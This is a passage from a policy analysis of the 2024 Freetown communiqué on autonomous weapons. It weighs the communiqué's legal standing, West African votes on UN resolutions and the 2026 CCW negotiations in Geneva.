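CARICOM's declaration also differs from the communiqué on the spread of weapons. Caribbean governments wanted the treaty itself to take account of "the risks of diversion to non-state actors" (CARICOM, 2023) and of the problems that autonomous weapons pose for policing and border security. Two clauses of the Freetown preamble express the same concern, but the commitments don't mention transfers, stockpiles or armed groups, which is surprising given how much Bio had stressed the danger.

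The Freetown communiqué leaves open which forum should negotiate a treaty. Belén's fourth action was to continue talks among the region's states and prepare recommendations for the CCW and other forums. The West African delegates replaced it with the clause about a regional position. Leaving the forum open was convenient for a group with eleven members in the CCW and four outside it, but the choice of forum largely determines whether a few opponents can stop a treaty. Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham argue in Just Security that like-minded states can negotiate a strong treaty in fifteen months or less when they decide by vote. A West African government could honour the first commitment by supporting either talks of that kind or talks under the CCW's consensus rule.

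The delegates also cited two African precedents. One was resolution 473 of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study* (2021). The Commission monitors the African Charter, the continent's main human rights treaty. According to the communiqué, the resolution drew attention to the need for meaningful human control over autonomy in weapons. It did, but weapons are a small part of the resolution, which deals with AI and robotics generally, including disinformation, data protection and access to the benefits of technology. Its concern about fair distribution of those benefits resembles the opening of the Freetown preamble.

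The resolution's sentence on weapons quotes the Commission's 2015 general comment on the right to life, which says that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets "should be subject to meaningful human control". Stop Killer Robots' *Momentum towards a new legal framework* attributes the sentence to the resolution itself. In the resolution's operative part, the Commission appealed to states to keep all AI with far-reaching consequences for people under meaningful human control, and wanted that norm codified as a human rights principle. This is much broader than the Freetown commitments, though the Commission did not ask for a weapons treaty.

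The other precedent was the African Group's 2021 call in Geneva for a treaty with rules "to ensure meaningful human control", as the communiqué summarises it. The first Freetown commitment states no such purpose. The African Group had been blunter in 2018, when it described giving up control to machines as "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant", in a passage that the African Commission quotes. The Freetown commitments are therefore vaguer about the content of a treaty than what African diplomats had already said in Geneva. The communiqué did add a commitment specifically in the name of West African states, some of which had no seat in those talks.

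### Legal standing

The communiqué is a statement by "representatives of ECOWAS Member States", not one of the instruments ECOWAS uses to bind its members. The Authority can adopt Supplementary Acts, which add to the organisation's treaty and bind every member. The Council of Ministers can issue regulations, which apply directly in member states, and directives, which set a result and let each government choose the method. The communiqué contains no request for either body to adopt it.

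ECOWAS law places firmer duties on West African governments over truck weights than the communiqué does over autonomous weapons. In the *Sixty-Fifth Ordinary Session of the Authority of Heads of State and Government*, from the July 2024 summit, ECOWAS leaders direct member states to comply with the axle-load limits in a Supplementary Act on overloaded trucks.

A communiqué can also bind states under general international law, even if it is not an ECOWAS act. In 1978, in a dispute between Greece and Turkey over the Aegean Sea, the International Court of Justice accepted that a joint communiqué could be a binding agreement, depending on its terms and the circumstances in which the governments issued it. The court found that the Greek-Turkish communiqué was not an agreement to submit the dispute to the court.

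The wording of the Freetown communiqué and the circumstances of its adoption give little support to reading it as legally binding. Its main verbs are "support", "work towards", "promote" and "endorse", and it has no signatures or provision for entry into force. The African Union, in its listing of Bah's remarks, called the meeting a "workshop", and governments do not usually take on legal obligations at workshops. The commitments are political. A government that took part and later opposed negotiations would be going back on what its delegates had promised, and other states could hold that against it, but it would not be breaking the law.

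## Votes and statements at the UN since the conference

At the Freetown conference, West African delegates promised to support the negotiation of a treaty on autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly has voted on such weapons every year since, so their governments' votes can be compared with that promise. The votes are limited evidence of whether the governments kept it, because none of the resolutions opened treaty negotiations and eight of the fifteen governments were already voting yes before the conference.

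### The roll calls

UN General Assembly records list each country's vote on resolution 78/241, four months before the Freetown conference, and on the next resolution, 79/62, in December 2024. The fifteen states that belonged to ECOWAS in April 2024 voted as follows.

| States | 78/241, 22 December 2023 | 79/62, 2 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Côte d'Ivoire, The Gambia, Ghana, Nigeria, Senegal, Togo | Yes | Yes |
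| Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Sierra Leone | Did not vote | Yes |
| Niger | Abstained | Yes |
| Mali | No | Yes |
| Benin | Did not vote | Did not vote |

Support rose from eight votes in 2023 to fourteen in 2024, but much of the rise may reflect better attendance rather than the conference, because four of the six new votes came from states that had not voted in 2023. One of them, Sierra Leone, had co-sponsored resolution 78/241, so it is very unlikely to have missed that vote out of opposition. The Assembly held the 2023 vote three days before Christmas, and 26 of its 193 members did not take part. Only nine were absent in 2024, when it voted at the start of December.

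Votes in the rest of Africa changed in much the same way. Six African states outside ECOWAS also missed the 2023 vote: the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eswatini, Malawi, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Somalia. All except São Tomé and Príncipe voted yes a year later, as did four of the five ECOWAS absentees. Madagascar, which had abstained in 2023, also voted yes. A West African conference probably didn't cause these changes outside ECOWAS, and whatever did may also have caused the changes within it. The numbers are small, though, so the Freetown conference could have persuaded one or two governments without this comparison showing it.

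A yes vote is also weak evidence that a government wants a treaty. The United States voted yes both times, although campaigners had been blaming it since 2021 for holding up a treaty in Geneva. Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* identifies the main new step in resolution 79/62 as ordering informal talks in New York in 2025 on the dangers of autonomous weapons and possible ways to control them. That was too much for Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine, which abstained in 2024 after voting yes in 2023, so the West African votes were not a pure formality.

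Resolution 80/57, from 2025, would be a better test because its text is closer to what the delegates endorsed in Freetown. In the preamble, the UN General Assembly refers to a binding instrument with "a two-tier approach of prohibitions and regulations" and notes the New York talks with appreciation. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the resolution calls on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". It passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, but the UN General Assembly entry gives only those totals, not how any West African state voted. The headline figure in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* is also only a total. That article is undated, but its figure matches none of the earlier votes on the subject, so it is probably from 2026.

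On 6 November 2025, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, voted on a draft about artificial intelligence in the military domain. The Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) shows fourteen of the fifteen states in favour and no recorded vote for Cabo Verde. Nigeria co-sponsored the draft, and Russia and the United States voted against it. Military AI is a broader subject than autonomous weapons, since it also covers software for planning and intelligence, so the vote is weak evidence of these governments' positions on a weapons treaty. It does show that West African governments were willing to vote against both powers on a related issue.

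### Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger

Mali was the only country to change from no to yes between the 2023 and 2024 votes. In November 2023 it had also voted against the draft of resolution 78/241 in the First Committee, along with only Belarus, India, Niger and Russia, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023).

According to the UN General Assembly record, Russia's delegate told the committee that his country would vote against the whole draft and, separately, against its third and fourth paragraphs. Those paragraphs invited outside views and brought the subject back to the Assembly, which widened the debate beyond Geneva. Mali's military government depended heavily on Russian fighters at the time and may have followed Russia's lead, but Burkina Faso's military rulers were also close to Russia and voted yes in both years.

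Niger voted no in November 2023, abstained that December and voted yes in 2024. The first change came before the Freetown conference, so the conference cannot have caused it. The conference could have caused the second, but no report records Niger or Mali attending. Both were also within two months of leaving ECOWAS by December 2024, so it would be a little odd for them to adopt the region's position then. They may have had their own reason for the change, such as the spread of armed drones among the groups they were fighting, although nothing in the voting record confirms this.

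The three governments also voted differently from Russia on the military AI draft in 2025, supporting the text as a whole. But none of them took part in any of the fourteen separate votes on its paragraphs, although all three voted on individual paragraphs of a nuclear disarmament draft from Myanmar in the same session. They may have preferred not to take sides on passages that Russia disliked, or they may have had no instructions for so many votes.

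The departures of January 2025 did not weaken the bloc's voting record, because all the open dissent had come from Mali and Niger, two of the states that left. None of the twelve remaining members had voted against either resolution or abstained, and eleven of them voted yes in 2024.

### What Sierra Leone and the African Group said

Fawundu (2025), a senior official in Sierra Leone's foreign ministry, addressed the First Committee on 9 October 2025, while his country chaired ECOWAS. He supported "ongoing UN efforts toward a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems" and introduced one passage with the words "As Chair of ECOWAS". But he said near the start that he was speaking "in our national capacity", so it is doubtful that he spoke for the other members.

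Fawundu did not mention the Freetown conference or its communiqué. He stressed the importance of the "Path Towards the Negotiation Process of a Legally Binding Instrument", part of the conference's official theme, but attributed it to resolution 78/241. The Assembly adopted no such path in that resolution. Most likely somebody in the ministry reused wording from the conference papers and attributed it to the wrong document. The communiqué probably played little part in the region's diplomacy by then, since even the host did not cite it when addressing the UN as ECOWAS chair.

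Fawundu went further than the communiqué. He called for "subregional accountability standards" and for operational frameworks covering how states buy, transfer and deploy autonomous weapons. This resembles the African Union's suggestion in Freetown that ECOWAS put the weapons under its own convention. Fawundu's proposal also implies that some West African armies will own autonomous weapons, since a government that wanted to ban the whole category would not need procurement standards.

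Bah had also urged Sierra Leone to use its seat on the Security Council to promote rules on autonomous weapons. The Council activities that Fawundu listed, an informal meeting in April 2025 and a high-level debate planned for that November, were about small arms. They largely did not act on Bah's suggestion, though the choice is easy to defend because small arms kill far more people in West Africa than autonomous weapons do.

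The clearest African support for negotiations came in 2026 from the African Group, which speaks for the continent's CCW parties in Geneva. According to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, the African Group told the expert group's March session that it supported a legally binding instrument. At the final session, which began on 31 August, it called the draft elements "a sufficient foundation for negotiations". In both statements it nominally spoke for the region's eleven CCW parties, including Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger.

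This statement is much closer to the first Freetown commitment than any General Assembly vote is, because the African Group was asking for negotiations on a particular text. Its authority is hard to judge, though, because a group statement can reflect the work of a few active delegations while the rest raise no objection. Automated Decision Research names 25 countries that each spoke at least five times in March 2026, and none of them is African. The position also cannot be attributed to the Freetown conference, since the African Group had called for a binding treaty three years before it.

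Automated Decision Research counted 76 states that backed negotiations on the draft elements. Seventy of them were CCW parties, a majority of the convention's members. Twenty-six of the 76 first expressed this support in March, and the African Group's statement probably accounts for many of them. Brazil's separate statement for 47 countries specified negotiations "within the CCW", so the total cannot be read as support for moving the talks elsewhere.

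There is no public sign that ECOWAS's own leaders or ministers have adopted the communiqué, held a second conference or started work on the standards Fawundu wanted. In July 2026 Francess Piagie Alghali, who had presented the communiqué at its adoption as Sierra Leone's deputy foreign minister, became ECOWAS commissioner for peace and security. She now holds the portfolio that Musah held at the time of the conference and is well placed to revive the subject, although a commissioner can only propose rules that member states would have to accept.

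Follow-up by the African Union is also hard to find. Fawundu recalled that the AU's Peace and Security Council had called for a continental strategy on illicit firearms and "emerging weapons systems", but he did not say that anyone had produced one.

### How the Geneva talks ended

The expert group finished its work on 5 September 2026. Nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The definition is part of an expert report and is not binding. Løvold of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, described the report as heavily watered down. The African Group had endorsed the draft at the start of that final week, before the last round of negotiations.

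The CCW's review conference then met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what should come next. Guterres asked the delegates by video to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Seven countries, none of them African, had proposed opening negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

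Løvold tracked how the proposal's wording changed during the week. Early on, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the key terms were in square brackets, which the UN uses to mark disputed text, and "consider and formulate" was offered in place of "negotiate". On Friday, the proposed protocol became a "framework protocol", which hardly anyone in the room seemed to understand. Treaty supporters then gave up the protocol and offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.

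At around two on Saturday morning, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions. The parties agreed to elaborate an instrument by 2028 but did not settle whether it would be binding.

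The final Geneva text omits negotiation, binding force, and prohibitions and regulations, the main terms of the first Freetown commitment. It keeps little more than the original proposal's date, which is two years after the one Guterres had set for concluding a treaty.

The UN and campaigners disagreed about the result. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Nakamitsu calling it a "significant achievement", though she conceded that the glass could be half full or half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said it amounted to "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

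Nakamitsu's reading has some merit. The expert group's mandate was running out, and without an agreement the CCW could have ended up with no process on autonomous weapons. States are also now supposed to produce an instrument, not just formulate elements of one. But the campaigners make the stronger case about what the text requires. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weakening to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and either can object again in 2028, when the parties decide whether the instrument will be binding.

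It is harder to establish what West African governments did that week. About a dozen states supported a faster timetable in working paper CCW/CONF.VII/WP.7, which would have given negotiators one year. Løvold does not name these states. Neither he nor the Associated Press mentions a West African speaker, but they mention few speakers from anywhere. Given the African Group's September statement, the region's CCW parties probably belonged to the majority that wanted negotiations. They accepted the weaker text along with everyone else. This did not breach the Freetown commitment, since refusing would not have brought a treaty any closer.

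### Whether to negotiate without the military powers

After this outcome, states that want a treaty could try to negotiate one without Russia and the United States. One objection is that such a treaty would restrain only governments that were not going to build the weapons anyway. This is a serious problem for Bio's argument about an arms race, because a treaty that binds Togo and Ireland would not directly slow one.

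Gberie replied that international law can establish accountability whether or not a state has joined, but this is not true of treaty law. A better reply is that a treaty could have some effect in West Africa without any of the main producers, provided that the buyers joined and kept to it. West African armies mostly import their armed drones, and Türkiye, a major supplier to the region, abstained in both 2023 and 2024. If Türkiye stayed outside a treaty and its customers joined, the customers could no longer lawfully buy the banned models. They could also refuse to let foreign forces use those models on their territory.

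The 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines is the usual precedent. Its supporters negotiated it outside the CCW after the convention's parties had agreed only to restrict mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but all fifteen West African states did. Legal trade in the mines has almost stopped, which supports Gberie's view. But armed groups in the Sahel make their own, and in 2025 five countries that border Russia decided to leave the treaty because they wanted mines for defence. The precedent suggests that a treaty without the great powers can shrink a market, but that it has much less effect on insurgents and may lose members that feel threatened. Autonomous weapons may also be harder to stigmatise than mines, because they could be much more useful in battle and a software update can be enough to create one.

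For supporters who accept that trade-off, the General Assembly is the most obvious alternative. Russia could not block a negotiating mandate there, and the four West African states outside the CCW would have a say. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will now have to do so "elsewhere".

The main argument for staying in Geneva is that the military powers are present there. Negotiators there also have a draft to work from and a deadline. Moving now would give Russia and the United States an excuse to stop cooperating, and small diplomatic missions would struggle to follow two sets of talks. The large majorities in New York do not prove that the Assembly would agree to take over, since its resolutions have repeatedly directed states back to the CCW and it has never voted on opening treaty negotiations of its own.

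The case for keeping the talks in Geneva was stronger before November 2026. Including the military powers is valuable only if they might eventually accept binding rules, and Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate". A reasonable compromise would be to continue in Geneva while preparing an Assembly mandate for 2028, so that another veto would have consequences. West African governments could support this without departing from the communiqué, which leaves the forum open. Those that are not parties to the CCW could join it in the meantime.
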